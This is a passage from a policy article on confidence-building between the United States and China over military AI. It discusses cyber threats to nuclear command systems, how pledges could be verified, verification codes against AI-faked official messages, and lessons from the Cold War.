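Chinese fears in this area may be justified. Jiang writes that the United States has for years pursued a strategy called "left of launch", which aims to disable enemy missiles before they take off, partly through cyberattacks on command systems. Washington could accept Sisson's rule and keep that option, because a person would still give the order. For the same reason, the rule would do little to reassure Beijing. Kahl's pledge would reassure Beijing more, but the United States would have to give up at least the AI-enabled version of a capability it may value.

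Neither government could confirm that the other was keeping its word. An investigator who found hostile code in a warning system might not learn who put it there, let alone whether a person or a program had decided to activate it. Jiang concedes that his measures fall far short of credible and verifiable assurances, but thinks doing nothing would make the security dilemma worse.

A government could break a pledge by mistake. Jiang notes that NC3 networks may be spread over many places and include equipment with civilian or conventional military uses, and wants both sides to explore how to recognise and avoid these networks. The simplest method would be for each side to give the other a list, but that would also identify targets. Sun thinks separating nuclear from conventional systems is often infeasible, and would put more effort into judging quickly what an incident means.

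A pledge could still affect decisions inside each government. A commander planning a cyber operation against a satellite ground station would have to ask whether the station also carried nuclear messages, and a lawyer might refuse to approve the operation. That would lower the risk of an attack on NC3 that no leader intended, although the rival could not see these checks. Persuading governments to make even this pledge may be difficult. Jiang recalls that a 2021 joint report by Chinese and American experts drew attention to cyber threats to nuclear command, but that the two countries' policies did not reflect it.

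### Messages that someone has faked

Any of the channels described so far could carry a false message. Someone might use AI to imitate an American defence secretary's voice, call Beijing and announce that a strike was under way. Kahl proposed that both governments promise never to use AI to simulate or manipulate official communications, and agree on ways to verify text and voice messages. For example, an officer might ask the caller for a code that the two sides had exchanged in person, and disregard the call until he or she had confirmed it on a second line.

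Using codes to verify who sent a message is one of the easier measures to accept, because both governments need to know whom they are talking to and neither has to reveal anything about its weapons. A code can confirm that a message came from the defence secretary's office, but not that the message is true. Strict checks could also delay a real warning if someone lost the codes or an attack damaged the equipment.

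Fakes that circulate in public are harder to handle. Dong writes that anyone can now make a realistic video in minutes, while forensic experts may need days or weeks to examine it. A fake video of an American drone firing on Chinese sailors could bring crowds into the streets long before the experts finish. Dong recommends that the governments consult for a few hours before they respond politically. Dong also recommends that they make their technical standards compatible, so that each can read the labels showing where the other's AI-generated images came from.

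Dong admits that a leader can hardly ask an angry public to wait. The labels would help with images from ordinary commercial tools, but a forger who wanted to start a crisis would choose a tool that didn't add them. Private consultation seems more promising. Officials who had to condemn the supposed attack in public might still hold back their forces if Washington had shown them that the drone in the video was in a hangar at the time.

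### How far the Cold War is a guide

Lonergan thinks the history of American–Soviet confidence-building can offer some lessons for AI, but she sees important differences in both the technology and the relations between the two powers. Washington and Beijing both want the military advantages of AI and fear some of its consequences. She adds that China's leaders also judge AI by whether it endangers the Communist Party's rule, so an American who offered to discuss security risks might have a narrower set of risks in mind than a Chinese counterpart would.

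Scholars cited by Freeman and McFarland point to the difference in military strength between China and the United States. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the Soviet Union was roughly the equal of the United States, while China is weaker and so cannot be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing puts secrecy and the ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance. On this view, testing exchanges and exercise notices would disadvantage China more than the United States. Verification codes and a text line would burden both sides about equally, so they may be better places to start.

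Fear also drove the Cold War superpowers to talk. They set up their hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and some believe China will take crisis communication seriously only after a comparable scare. Freeman and McFarland think waiting for one is too dangerous.

Critics in Washington charge that talks encourage accommodation of Beijing and that any agreement would bind the United States more tightly than China. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (May 2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler accept that China's record is poor, citing a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity, but argue that diplomats can deliver firm warnings as well as concessions. They also think the United States would risk little because its established policy on military AI lets its diplomats speak with authority. In June 2026, however, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous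 weapons. Until the new text appears, American diplomats will find it harder to tell their Chinese counterparts what the policy is.
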